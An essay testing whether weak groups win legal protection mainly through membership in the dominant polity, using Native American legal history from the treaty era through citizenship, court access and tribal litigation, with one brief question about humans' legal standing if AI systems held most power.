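# Membership in the dominant polity as the condition for legal protection of the weak

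## The claim and the history it rests on

The membership thesis holds that courts and legislatures protect a weak group mainly once it has a recognised place inside the state that decides its fate, through legal status, lawyers, votes, or allies among the full members, and that until then the group depends on promises that few people with any power have a reason to keep. This state is the dominant polity. A polity is a political community with its own law, courts and way of making decisions, and the dominant one is the one whose institutions settle its disputes with the weaker group. The main historical case is that of Native Americans in the United States, whom the federal government treated first as separate nations, later as dependents and finally as citizens.

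Hannah Arendt made a closely related argument about the stateless people of the twentieth century. Critical Legal Thinking's *Hannah Arendt* (2019) summarizes her view as being that human rights are in effect "the rights of members", so a person first needs a right to belong to some political community. Her evidence was what happened to people whose governments took away their nationality. They still had the rights of man in theory, but according to an essay from Verso Books, they insisted on their nationality all the more and pressed for readmission to a national community, without success. The membership thesis sets a stricter condition than Arendt did, because it requires a place in the polity that has the courts and the army. Native Americans always belonged to political communities of their own, and that did not keep settlers off their land.

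Membership in the polity matters even when the law already contains a right, and *Rights and Votes* (Levinson, 2012) traces one explanation to James Madison. He reasoned that a right works against a majority only if someone stronger can enforce it, and in a republic no one is stronger than the majority. Madison therefore expected majorities to override such rights when it mattered, and preferred to give vulnerable groups enough political power to defend themselves. Abel Upshur said more bluntly at a Virginia constitutional convention that no "paper guarantee was ever yet worth any thing" unless most of the community had an interest in keeping it. Southern slaveholders reasoned the same way and sought extra political power in Washington, so the mechanism does not depend on whether a group deserves protection.

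### Four forms of membership

Membership comes in four forms. Legal status is a position the law gives a person or group, such as the citizenship Congress extended in 1924 to all Native Americans born in the country. Lawyers bring the group's claims and keep bringing them, as the Native American Rights Fund (NARF) has done since 1970. Votes are ballots the group's members can actually cast, as Black southerners could in the years after the Reconstruction Act of 1867. Allies are full members of the dominant polity who act for people outside it. One such ally, Senator Eugene Casserly of California, unsuccessfully opposed Congress's move in 1871 to stop making treaties with Native nations, warning of "a great scheme of spoliation", as American Indian magazine's *1871* recounts.

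Levinson observes that a right can guarantee an outcome, but only on a narrow range of issues, while votes give some influence over almost everything but guarantee nothing. Votes may also do little for a small minority. Native Americans and Alaska Natives, counting people of mixed descent, made up about 1.5 per cent of the population in 2007, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Any protection they gained from voting had to come in particular states and districts, or with help from courts. A group may also need political power to get its rights enforced, and rights before it can use political power.

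A group can also seek protection by staying out of the dominant polity and making its own decisions in a community of its own, which Levinson calls exit. The Native American version is tribal sovereignty, the authority of a Native nation to govern itself as a separate polity. The Native political theorist Vine Deloria saw Native advocacy as a "power movement", which The ALI Adviser contrasts with the rights movements that shaped American law on race. The membership thesis does not describe very well what a tribe gains when it wins back control of its own courts.

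### Necessary, sufficient, or the main cause

Three different claims pass under the name of the thesis, and it is easy to defend one with evidence for another.

Someone might hold that no group gets legal protection without membership in the dominant polity. One clear case of a court or legislature protecting people who had no status, lawyers, votes or allies would refute this. But every protective decision comes from a judge or legislator, who is a full member of the dominant polity. If that official automatically counts as an ally, no counterexample is possible and the claim is empty. So "ally" has to mean someone who takes up the outsiders' cause, which excludes a judge who applies a general rule to whoever comes into court. Lawyers raise a milder form of the same problem. Hardly anyone wins a large case without one, so a lawyer's involvement in a victory is rather weak evidence for the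 claim.

The claim might instead mean that membership is sufficient to make a group safe. A group that had membership and still lost its land or its government would refute that, and there are possible examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, a generation after all Native Americans had become citizens, Congress ended federal recognition of about 109 tribes, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026). A defender can answer that citizenship is only one form of membership, and that some of those citizens had only just gained the vote. But if membership has to include secure status, good lawyers, usable votes and influential allies before it makes a group safe, then the claim covers only groups that are no longer very weak.

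The word "mainly" in the thesis commits its defenders only to the claim that membership is the main cause of protection among several. No single case can settle that. A pattern of cases would count against it if protection failed to improve when membership did, improved well before membership, or followed the group's strength or public opinion more closely than it followed membership. Dates alone cannot rule out that groups may gain membership only because they have already grown stronger or because opinion has already turned. Strength or opinion would then be producing protection through membership.

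Protection here means that a court or legislature prevented, stopped or compensated a loss. A right on paper does not count, and neither does a favourable judgment that officials ignore. Some cases are still hard to score, so it is usually better to ask how much protection a group got, and how soon, than whether it got any. The Kiowas of the southern Plains lost over 90 per cent of their land between 1887 and 1934. In 1955 a federal commission awarded them, together with the Comanches and Plains Apaches, $2 million for illegal takings, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. That compensation counts as protection, but it came decades late, when many of the people who had lost the land were dead.

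### Two rival explanations

Protection may simply depend on the weaker side's own bargaining power. A strong group gets good terms because fighting it is expensive, and when it weakens, the terms get worse despite earlier promises. Ely Parker, a Tonawanda Seneca who ran federal Indian affairs from 1869 to 1871, defined a treaty in these terms, as an agreement between two sovereign powers, each with enough force "to compel a compliance with the obligations incurred".

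The best measurement on this side comes from Spirling (2014), *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, a study of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. Spirling converted the texts to machine-readable form, compared their language numerically, and placed each on a scale from less to more harsh in what it required of the tribe. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes. A change of procedure in 1871, which took treaty-making away from the president and gave the House of Representatives more say, made little difference. Spirling concludes that institutional arrangements do little for the weaker party in the face of overwhelming power.

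That result is serious for anyone who puts much weight on legal forms. It is less damaging to the membership thesis than it looks, because the 1871 change only altered which Americans did the negotiating and gave no Native person a vote or a seat. The tribes dealt with the United States as outsiders for most of the period, so Spirling's scale mainly shows how non-members fare as they weaken. Both explanations predict that they fare badly.

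The other rival explanation is that moral norms extend to outsiders. Judges and the public come to believe that certain things may not be done to anyone, and they act on that belief even when the victims are outside the polity and cannot retaliate. Casserly appealed to something like this when he spoke of national dishonour. In 1942 the Supreme Court described the United States as having "charged itself with moral obligations of the highest responsibility and trust" toward the tribes. Levinson notes that some constitutional theorists think courts should protect groups such as resident aliens because those groups cannot vote. If courts regularly did so out of principle, it would seriously weaken the membership thesis. But moral language alone is weak evidence, since American judges also used it to justify taking power away from the people they spoke of protecting.

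### From treaties to 1970

For the purposes of federal law, a tribe is a Native people with its own government. A federally recognised tribe is one that the United States formally deals with as a government, and there were 575 in 2026. Treaties were formal agreements between a tribe's government and the United States, which made its first with the Delawares in 1778. By 1871 the Senate had ratified 370, by the Bureau of Indian Affairs' count, and left at least 45 others unratified. Early on, treaties were practical because the colonising powers could not defeat the Native nations by force. After 1812 the balance of population shifted toward the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land, with consent that negotiators often got by fraud or duress, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln.

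American law recognised tribal sovereignty throughout this period. In 1832 the Supreme Court called the tribes "distinct, independent political communities". But this separate status also meant exclusion. When the Fourteenth Amendment made birth in the country a basis for citizenship in 1868, Congress side-stepped the position of Native peoples by excluding "Indians not taxed", as Bunk's *The Ambivalent History of Indigenous Citizenship* explains. This excluded most Native people. Three years later Congress ended treaty-making, though existing treaties stayed in force. It attached the ban to an appropriations bill late in the session, without a recorded vote and without consulting any tribal leader. Parker supported the change, and he and other reformers now described Native Americans as "wards".

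Wardship is the doctrine that Native Americans were dependents under federal guardianship. Plenary power is the doctrine that Congress has near-complete authority over Native affairs, including authority to break treaties. The Supreme Court derived plenary power from wardship in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). Congress had passed a law sending major crimes between Native Americans on tribal land to federal court, and the government defended it under the constitutional clause on commerce with the tribes. The Court rejected that argument as strained. It ultimately relied on the tribes' weakness and dependence, which it said gave the United States a duty to protect them and, with that duty, the power to govern them. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Court upheld Congress's power to override treaties, again citing the tribes' weakness.

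Plenary power is still law, though judges have grown uneasy with it. When the Supreme Court refused to reconsider *Kagama* in *Veneno v. United States*, Gorsuch (2025) dissented, joined by one other justice, and called plenary power a theory that "should make this Court blush". *The Indian Treaty Power* (Emory, 2026) points out that the doctrine also underlies most of the federal statutes meant to benefit tribes, including those on education, health care and child welfare. But Congress can withdraw what it gives under plenary power, and the University of Alaska Fairbanks notes that it can even terminate a tribe's status. For the membership thesis, wardship is an example of protection without membership, in which the guardian decides what the ward needs and the ward has little say. The Bureau of Indian Affairs now describes the government as a trustee of Native property and denies that it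 is a guardian of Native people.

Native Americans gained US citizenship in stages. From 1887, under the policy of allotment, federal officials divided reservations into individual plots, often granting citizenship along with them, and in 1924 Congress granted citizenship to all who still lacked it. Citizenship did not guarantee the vote, because states largely controlled who could cast a ballot. They turned Native citizens away on grounds of reservation residence, tribal enrolment, taxation or incompetence, and NARF's *The Promise of Citizenship* (2024) finds that direct restrictions were still in law in 1957. Several states barred people under guardianship from voting and put Native Americans, as wards, in that class. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' own history mistakenly dates both citizenship and the vote to 1924.

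Federal policy toward tribal governments swung back and forth in the same decades. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and encouraged tribes to organise governments. Congress later turned to ending federal recognition of tribes, a policy known as termination that was still formally in place when NARF opened in 1970.

### A good test and a limited one

This history is useful because Native Americans gained different forms of membership at different times. If they had gained them all at once, it would be impossible to tell from their history which form mattered. All were citizens by 1924, but states could still keep some of them from voting in 1957, and a lasting national organisation of lawyers appeared only in 1970. If protection improved at one of these dates but not at another, that is some evidence about which form of membership was responsible.

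The dates are less clear-cut than they look. The United States had made some Native people citizens by treaty as early as 1817, more than half were citizens before the 1924 act, and tribes had hired lawyers long before 1970. Other things were changing too. Some 25,000 Native Americans and Alaska Natives served in the Second World War, and the civil rights movement changed both the law and white opinion. These causes are hard to separate within one country with one constitution.

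Not all Native people wanted citizenship, which the thesis treats as the remedy. Many feared that it would bring property taxes, and that officials would then seize their land for unpaid tax and sell it to white buyers. In December 1924 the chiefs of the Onondaga Nation wrote to President Coolidge to ask for the repeal of the citizenship act. Because some Native people preferred to govern themselves, their history is an awkward test of whether membership in the dominant polity protects the weak.

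Humanity as a whole could one day become the weaker party if AI systems came to do most of a society's work and hold most of the power to enforce or change its rules. Could humans then keep a recognised place in the legal order, and would that place protect them?

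## Legal status and access to the courts

A court cannot protect anyone whose claim it refuses to hear. In the nineteenth century, standing (the legal capacity to bring such a claim) depended heavily on how American judges classified the claimant.

The Constitution limits federal courts to certain kinds of cases. Some qualify because of the parties, such as a state and a foreign state, citizens of two different states, or an American and a foreigner. Others qualify because they involve a subject such as a treaty or a federal statute. In his dissent in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a Supreme Court case about citizenship by birth, Justice Samuel Alito notes that federal courts could hear suits between citizens and aliens from 1789. But people whom judges classed as neither citizens nor foreigners had trouble using the federal courts.

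### The Cherokee cases

From 1828, Georgia passed laws extending its authority over Cherokee country and annulling the Cherokees' own laws, although federal treaties guaranteed them the land. The Cherokee Nation went directly to the Supreme Court for an order to stop the state. It could begin a case there only if it was a "foreign state" under the Constitution, which became the question in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831).

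Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokees were a distinct political society, able to govern themselves, but denied that they were a foreign nation. The Commerce Clause lists foreign nations, states and Indian tribes separately, which he took as a sign that the drafters did not regard tribes as foreign nations. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction, and it did not decide whether Georgia had broken the law. Two justices dissented, arguing that a people with its own government and treaties counted as a foreign nation. This is an odd case for the membership thesis, because the Court would have heard the Cherokees' claim if it had considered them foreign.

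Marshall hinted that the Court might still rule on Cherokee rights "in a proper case with proper parties". Such a case reached the Court within a year. Georgia required white people living in Cherokee country to hold a state licence and swear loyalty to the state. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, refused, and a Georgia court sentenced him and ten others to four years' hard labour. Nine accepted pardons, but Worcester and a colleague, Elizur Butler, appealed.

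In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall held that Georgia's law "can have no force" in Cherokee country, since the Cherokees were a distinct community with their own territory and only the federal government could deal with them. He reversed Worcester's conviction. Georgia, which had sent no lawyer to argue the case, ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who favoured removing the tribes to the west, did not try to enforce it. The governor released Worcester and a fellow missionary in January 1833, after they had given up the legal fight. By then the state was distributing Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. In 1835 a minority faction of Cherokees signed a treaty surrendering the homeland. The Senate ratified it with the minimum number of votes required, despite a large public campaign against removal, and in 1838 soldiers forced out most of the Cherokees who remained.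 Perhaps 4,000 of some 16,000 Cherokees died, though historians dispute the figure.

The two cases differed in procedure as well as in who brought the claim, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of citizenship. The Court refused to hear the Cherokees' claim against Georgia, while Worcester, a white citizen, brought much the same claim and won. But the Cherokee Nation was trying to start a lawsuit in the Supreme Court, whereas Worcester was appealing against a criminal conviction. A statute of 1789 let the Court review state judgments that rejected a claim under a federal treaty, and it did not limit such appeals to citizens.

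A Cherokee defendant had already sought Supreme Court review. In 1830 Georgia convicted George Tassel of killing another Cherokee on Cherokee land. Marshall agreed to review the conviction and summoned the state to answer. Georgia's legislature resolved to defy him, and the state hanged Tassel on Christmas Eve, before the Court could hear the case. So being Cherokee did not bar a defendant from review. The more important difference was how Georgia treated the claimants. It hanged Tassel within days, but it offered the missionaries pardons and kept them in prison, and they were still alive when they won their case.

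The contrast therefore gives only modest support to the idea that citizenship gave people access to the courts, and none to the idea that access was enough to protect them. On the definition of protection used here, Worcester's victory protected no Cherokee land, because the officials who would have had to enforce it answered to voters who wanted that land and to no Cherokee voters. This fits both Madison's worry about rights held against a majority and the rival view that protection depends on power. Judges still cite *Worcester* on the limits of state authority in Native territory, although the Supreme Court has narrowed the rule considerably.

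### Dred Scott and the meaning of "citizen"

Dred Scott's case shows much more clearly how a person's status could bar him from court. Scott, who was enslaved in Missouri, had lived for years with his owner, an army surgeon, in Illinois and the Wisconsin Territory, where slavery was illegal. He sued for his freedom on that ground. After losing in Missouri's highest court, he turned to the federal courts, as a citizen of Missouri suing a citizen of New York. The case could go forward only if he was a citizen. Scott argued in his brief that for this purpose "it is only necessary that he should have acquired a domicil", meaning a permanent home.

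In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that no descendant of slaves, enslaved or free, could be a citizen under the Constitution. As the Supreme Court recounted in 2026, Taney conceded that such people were born in the country and owed allegiance to its government, which were the usual tests of citizenship under the common law, the judge-made law America inherited from England. He still excluded them because of their ancestry. A state could grant them its own citizenship, but that would not make them part of the national political community. Scott therefore could not sue in federal court, although a visiting foreigner could sue an American there.

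Taney found that the Court had no power to hear the case, but he also held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. A son of Scott's first owner freed Scott and his family less than three months after the decision, and Scott died the following year. The ruling on citizenship stood until after the Civil War, when Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868.

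People could have some legal status without citizenship. Dred Scott first sued in a Missouri state court, where a jury found in his favour in 1850. A Missouri statute let people held as slaves sue for their freedom and allowed judges to assign them lawyers. Several hundred brought such suits in St. Louis, and many won. They were not citizens and could not vote, but the narrow right to bring this one type of claim was enough to free some of them. That protection was fragile. In 1852, as the national conflict over slavery grew worse, Missouri's highest court abandoned its own earlier decisions and overturned Scott's verdict.

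### Persons without citizenship

Standing Bear, a chief of the small Ponca tribe, won his freedom in 1879 without being a citizen. The federal government had moved the Poncas from their home on the Niobrara River to Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma, where many of them died, including Standing Bear's son. In January 1879 Standing Bear set out north with about thirty others to bury his son in the old homeland. Soldiers under General George Crook arrested them in Nebraska. Two Omaha lawyers, working without a fee, applied for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify a prisoner's detention to a judge.

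In *Standing Bear v. Crook*, the government argued that a Native American could not seek a writ of habeas corpus because he was not a citizen. Judge Elmer Dundy disagreed, because Congress had made the writ available to "persons" and a Native American is a person. He also held that Standing Bear had a right to leave his tribe, and that no law allowed the army to force him back to Indian Territory in peacetime. He ordered the release of Standing Bear and his group.

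The government's appeal failed. Standing Bear stayed in Nebraska, and in 1881 Congress voted the Poncas compensation. The Poncas thus gained real protection without citizenship or the vote, though they had good lawyers and sympathetic newspapermen. But that protection was limited. The army's commanding general, William Sherman, instructed his officers that the ruling covered only the particular Poncas in the case. When Standing Bear's brother Big Snake relied on it to leave the Ponca reservation in Indian Territory, soldiers brought him back, and one of them shot him dead during a later arrest. Dundy had also freed Standing Bear as an individual who had cut his ties with his tribe, so his reasoning did little for the Poncas as a people with a claim to their land.

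John Elk had also left his tribe, and the same two lawyers took his case. Native News Online describes him as a member of the Omaha Tribe, but the Supreme Court's opinion does not name his tribe, and other accounts usually identify him as Ho-Chunk (Winnebago). In 1880 he tried to register to vote in Omaha, where he lived, and the registrar, Charles Wilkins, turned him away. Elk sued for damages. The question was whether a man born into a tribe became a citizen under the Fourteenth Amendment once he had left it and settled among other Americans.

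Elk could bring his case in federal court because, since 1875, federal courts had been able to hear any large enough claim arising under the Constitution, whatever the parties' citizenship. But he lost on the merits. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), Justice Horace Gray held that the Fourteenth Amendment gave citizenship at birth only to people "completely subject" to the political jurisdiction of the United States. A child born into a tribe did not meet that test, and neither did a foreign ambassador's child. Moving to Omaha did not make Elk a citizen, because becoming one after birth required the government's consent through a treaty or statute.

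Elk could not apply for naturalisation as an immigrant might, because the general naturalisation law was open only to white people and people of African birth or descent. Even Taney, in *Dred Scott*, had written that a Native person who left the tribe and settled among white people would have the rights of any foreign immigrant. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting with one colleague, thought Elk had come under full American jurisdiction when he made his home in Omaha. He complained that the decision left a class of people with "no nationality whatever", which is close to the condition Arendt later described.

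Congress partly adopted Harlan's view in 1887, when the act that began allotment gave citizenship to Native people who lived apart from any tribe and had "adopted the habits of civilized life". People like Elk could now gain the citizenship he had wanted, on condition that they gave up living as members of another polity.

### Heard and lost

By 1900 a Native plaintiff with a lawyer could usually get into a federal court in some form. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, did so but was denied everything he asked for. A treaty of 1867 had promised the Kiowas and their neighbours that no further sale of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale but fell short of three-quarters, and many Kiowas said that interpreters had deceived them. Congress approved an altered version of the deal in 1900 anyway, and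 Lone Wolf sued the Secretary of the Interior, Ethan Hitchcock, to stop it.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could dispose of the land in breach of the treaty. The justices also declined to look into the alleged fraud, reasoning that power over tribal property was a political matter for Congress and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. The government had already opened the reservation to settlers by lottery in 1901, while the case was still in the courts.

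The Court refused to hear the claim in *Cherokee Nation* and heard the one in *Lone Wolf* in full, but the difference mattered little to the people losing the land. Access to a court helps only if the judge has a rule to apply against the other side, and under plenary power there was almost no such rule against Congress. The compensation of 1955 came from a body that Congress had created for the purpose.

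A guardian's authority normally ends when the ward comes of age, and in 1905 the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about citizenship. It held that Congress could not punish someone for selling liquor to a Native man who had received a land allotment and become a citizen, because his citizenship had placed him under ordinary state law.

The Court reversed itself in *United States v. Nice* (1916). The United States prosecuted Fred Nice for selling whiskey to George Carpenter, a Sioux landholder in South Dakota. Nice argued that Carpenter was a citizen and so should no longer be subject to special federal control. The justices unanimously rejected this argument and allowed the prosecution to proceed. Justice Willis Van Devanter wrote, "Citizenship is not incompatible with tribal existence or continued guardianship." Carpenter was not a party to the case, although it affected his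 freedom to buy alcohol.

This ruling helped Native people by allowing them to become citizens without their tribes dissolving or their trust land losing federal protection. But it also meant that they could remain wards after becoming citizens, a disadvantage that no other American adult of sound mind was likely to face.

### What the 1924 Act did

The Indian Citizenship Act, which became law on 2 June 1924, made citizens of "all non-citizen Indians born within the territorial limits of the United States". A proviso added that this would not "in any manner impair or otherwise affect" anyone's right to "tribal or other property". Congress passed the act partly to recognize Native service in the First World War. It covered about 125,000 people, out of a Native population of roughly 300,000.

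The 1924 act did not require anyone to apply, take an oath or leave a tribe, so Congress dropped the terms it had offered in 1887. The act's proviso protecting tribal property rights mattered because earlier grants of citizenship had often accompanied the division of tribal land, and a new citizen might reasonably have feared losing a share in what the tribe still held. After 1924 a person could be a full citizen and remain a member of a tribe with a stake in its land and funds. In *Nice*, the Supreme Court had already removed the legal objection to combining citizenship with tribal membership.

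The act removed the ground on which Elk had lost. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids the states to deny the vote on account of race, but it protects only citizens. Native plaintiffs could now invoke it, although several states found other reasons to turn them away. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, an American citizen is also a citizen of the state where he or she lives. Native people, who had been neither citizens nor foreigners, could therefore now sue someone from another state in federal court on the same footing as anyone else.

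The Indian Citizenship Act of 1924 left much of federal Indian law unchanged. Congress's plenary power over tribes did not depend on whether Native people were citizens, and *Lone Wolf* remained good law. Federal officials still controlled trust land and the money it earned. Above all, the act gave citizenship to individuals, while the largest losses had fallen on tribes, and citizenship alone did not allow a person to enforce a tribe's treaty. An 1863 statute had barred claims based on Indian treaties from the federal Court of Claims, where people sued the government for money. Until 1946, a tribe that wanted to bring such a claim generally had to persuade Congress to pass a special law.

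Citizenship on its own seems to have done little to prevent the loss of Native land, which had mattered most. Allotment continued for ten years after the 1924 grant of citizenship, until Congress ended it by statute. Citizenship was still useful, since it made later voting cases possible.

### *Trump v. Barbara*

*Elk* came up again at the Supreme Court in 2026, in a case about immigrants. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop treating children born in the country as citizens if their mothers were there unlawfully, or lawfully but temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. The Fourteenth Amendment makes citizens of people born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". The administration argued for a narrow reading of those words and, as Native News Online reported, supported its argument by citing *Elk*,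 a decision against a Native man who wanted to be a citizen.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the children are citizens at birth. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. They read "subject to the jurisdiction" as subject to the country's power to govern people within its territory, with a few narrow exceptions. Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but only because it conflicted with a federal statute, which he thought Congress could change. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch each wrote a dissent, and Gorsuch also joined Thomas's. Coyle (2026) points out in *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* that the vote was six to three against the order but only five to four on the Constitution.

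All the justices accepted that the amendment had left out people born into tribes, so each theory of the amendment had to explain why. Roberts explained the exclusion by tribal sovereignty. Early American judges had found that the tribes kept their "dominions" and that people born under them belonged to those nations. The United States had given up part of its jurisdiction over tribal members to preserve its relations with another sovereign, or something close to one, much as it does for the families of ambassadors. On this account, *Elk* simply applied an old rule and had no bearing on the children of immigrants.

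Thomas thought the amendment required complete jurisdiction, by which he meant that the United States was the person's legal home. Tribal members did not qualify because the tribes, not the United States, governed their marriages, inheritance and personal taxes. He also explained why Congress had dropped the phrase "Indians not taxed", which it had used in the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Senators worried that the phrase would exclude a Native person who had left the tribe but was too poor to owe tax, and that states could manipulate citizenship by changing their tax rules. If the majority excluded tribal members because they belonged to another sovereign nation, Thomas could not see why it should treat a visitor from China as any less foreign than a Cherokee.

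Alito's sharper objection was that if "jurisdiction" simply meant being subject to American law, the Fourteenth Amendment would have made every tribal member a citizen in 1868. Federal law reached tribal members in the 1860s whenever Congress wanted it to. Congress had extended federal criminal law into Native territory in 1817 and again in 1834, and several treaties described tribes as within the "jurisdiction" of the United States.

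This is a good argument, but those criminal statutes did not cover crimes committed by one Native person against another. Congress took jurisdiction over the most serious of these only in 1885, in the law that the Court upheld in *Kagama*. In 1868 the tribes still held some jurisdiction that the United States did not exercise, which is roughly what Roberts's explanation requires. The explanation is harder to accept for people born later. After *Kagama*, the United States claimed almost unlimited power to govern tribal members, yet for nearly forty years it kept treating many of them as non-citizens on the grounds that they had been born outside its full jurisdiction.

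Kavanaugh used the exclusion of tribal members to argue for wider exceptions. In 1898 the Court had listed four groups whose children were not citizens at birth, including tribal members. The only thing he could find that the groups had in common was that the parents were citizens of another nation. He thought it odd to guarantee citizenship to the children of people who had entered unlawfully but not to the children of tribal members.

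Jackson wrote separately about the amendment as a rejection of caste. She addressed the exclusion of tribal members only in a footnote, where she noted that Congress had dealt with it in 1924. Turtle Talk's *SCOTUS Confirms Constitutional Birthright Citizenship Right over Four Dissenters*, a post on a blog about Indian law, sees "possible seeds" for undoing *Elk* in her closing pages. She wrote there that being born on American soil should be enough, whatever a person's bloodline. But no other justice joined that passage, and she also joined Roberts's opinion in full, including the footnote that defends *Elk* as correctly reasoned.

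### Why Native citizenship still rests on a statute

No justice proposed to overrule *Elk*, so a child born into a tribe is still a citizen by act of Congress. Congress could pass such an act because, as Kavanaugh explained, the 1898 decision allowed it to remove exceptions to citizenship by birth but not to add new ones. Congress has since moved the 1924 rule into the general nationality law, where a separate clause covers people born to members of Native tribes and repeats the promise about tribal property.

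In principle, Congress could repeal that clause for children not yet born. It would find it much harder to take citizenship from people who already hold it, because the Supreme Court held in 1967 that Congress cannot do so without their consent. Roberts quoted one of the amendment's sponsors, who wanted to put the question of citizenship "beyond the legislative power", and described citizenship as "the right to have rights", a phrase that Arendt made famous. The Court has now confirmed that citizenship is beyond that power for most people born in the United States, though Coyle notes that a single changed vote could reverse the result. Native citizenship depends instead on Congress, which, under *Lone Wolf*, is also free to break its treaties.

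Some people in Indian law would not want the Court to overrule *Elk*. A Turtle Talk post calls the decision "contemptible" but welcomes the majority's comparison of tribal members to diplomats, which treats tribes as governments in their own right. A ruling that tribal members had always been fully subject to American jurisdiction would give them citizenship by constitutional right. Depending on the justices' reasoning, it could also weaken the claim that their nations were ever separate polities.

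## Lawyers and organizations that could keep suing

Standing Bear got his hearing in 1879 because two lawyers from Omaha worked for free, and his trial took two days. A tribe seeking payment for lost land had a much harder task, because it might have to reconstruct decades of government accounts and prove what a forest or a river valley had been worth two generations earlier. Its opponent, the United States, had salaried lawyers and lost nothing by waiting. Even a tribe with a good claim and a court willing to hear it could run out of money before the case was decided.

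### Repeat players and support structures

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, explained in general terms why some parties do much better in court than others. He distinguished one-shotters, who go to court rarely, like an injured driver or a spouse seeking a divorce, from repeat players, such as insurance companies and prosecutors, who fight the same kind of case over and over. The pure repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-run interests. Galanter called his essay speculative and treated the two types as ends of a scale.

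A repeat player knows what is coming, so it can draft the contract and keep the right records before any dispute begins. It has specialists on hand, knows the court clerks, and can take risks. Less obviously, it can "play for rules". A one-shotter wants to win this case and will sensibly take a settlement that leaves the law as it was. A repeat player can settle the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight those likely to produce a good one, so over many years the law comes to favour it. Galanter's example was the Solicitor General, the official who handles the federal government's cases in the Supreme Court. He approved an appeal to that court in only about a tenth of the government's appealable defeats, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought.

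A tribe that sued the federal government in 1900 was a one-shotter with nearly everything it owned at stake, facing the most experienced repeat player in the country. It could hardly give up its own land for the sake of a better rule later. If it lost, as Lone Wolf did, the bad rule applied to every other tribe as well.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive and change the law only in small steps, so the people who change it are those who can keep bringing cases. For a long time only large businesses could do so. In *The Rights Revolution*, Epp (1998) asked how people without wealth overcome this disadvantage. In the mid-1930s less than a tenth of the US Supreme Court's decisions concerned individual rights other than property rights, and by the late 1960s the share was almost 70 per cent. Epp gave most of the credit to what he called a support structure of advocacy organizations, lawyers and money,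 much of the money coming from government. Most other explanations credit bold judges, the Constitution or a change in popular attitudes.

Epp tested this by comparing the United States with India, Britain and Canada. Britain is the most useful comparison, because rights claims gained ground there despite conservative judges and the lack of a constitutional bill of rights. He accepted that judges still decide the cases. The difficult case for his theory is a group that has built a good support structure and then faces hostile judges, as the tribes did from the late 1980s.

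### Federal approval of tribes' lawyers

For most of American history, the government controlled whether a tribe could hire a lawyer. The 1871 appropriations act that ended treaty-making also required the Commissioner of Indian Affairs and the Secretary of the Interior to approve any contract to pay for work on a tribe's land or treaty claims. Fitzpatrick (2025), in *Federal Gatekeeping and Hollow Sovereignty*, finds that Congress legislated on tribes' contracts with lawyers at least eleven times over the next 130 years. From 1872 to 1958, tribes also had to sign these contracts before a judge, which meant long journeys for some. Even the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which was supposed to strengthen tribal governments, let a tribe hire a lawyer only if the Secretary approved the choice and the fee.

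These rules addressed a real problem. A House investigation reported in 1873 that lawyers were charging tribes large sums for little or no work, and a Senate subcommittee gave much the same reason for keeping the approval rule in 1953. But the rule gave control over a tribe's lawyer to the department the tribe was most likely to sue, as Lone Wolf had done. Officials could stop a lawsuit just by not acting on the lawyer's contract. In 1968 Congress provided that a contract counted as approved if officials did nothing for 90 days, but Fitzpatrick cites a tribe that waited a year for approval in the 1990s.

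Congress abolished the general requirement in 2000, though some tribal constitutions written under the 1934 act may still contain it. The change seems to have had little effect on litigation. Tribes had already been suing on a large scale for thirty years under the rule, so by then it was probably an inconvenience that didn't keep them out of court.

### A special act for each claim

The 1863 ban on treaty claims in the Court of Claims did more harm, and its effects are easier to measure. Several tribes had filed there after Congress created the court in 1855, but none of their cases had reached judgment when Congress barred new ones. After that, a tribe needed a special act of Congress to sue there. The Choctaws got the first such act in 1881, for claims that were already about fifty years old. Each tribe had to persuade Congress to let it sue at a time when most of its members could not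 vote.

Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission in 1946 to deal with the backlog of tribal claims. Its *Final Report*, which includes a history of the claims by Harvey Rosenthal, counts 39 claims filed in the 42 years before the citizenship act of 1924 and 37 in the three years after it. The increase suggests that citizenship helped tribes in court, though each of those 37 claims still needed a special act of Congress. Rosenthal gives citizenship some of the credit, but he gives more to public awareness of Native service in the First World War, which he says made Congress more willing to pass such acts. If he is right, the same goodwill contributed to both the citizenship act and the lawsuits.

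Tribes that got into court often still lost. By 1946 they had filed nearly 200 claims under special acts and had won damages in only 29. According to the National Archives' *Record Group 123*, the court dismissed most of the others on technicalities. A special act of 1920 let the Klamaths of Oregon and their neighbours sue over all their claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1935 that it did not cover a claim they had earlier signed away for a grossly inadequate sum. The Court counted it against them that they had not mentioned this claim when asking Congress for the act. The Klamaths got a second act from Congress and won in 1938.

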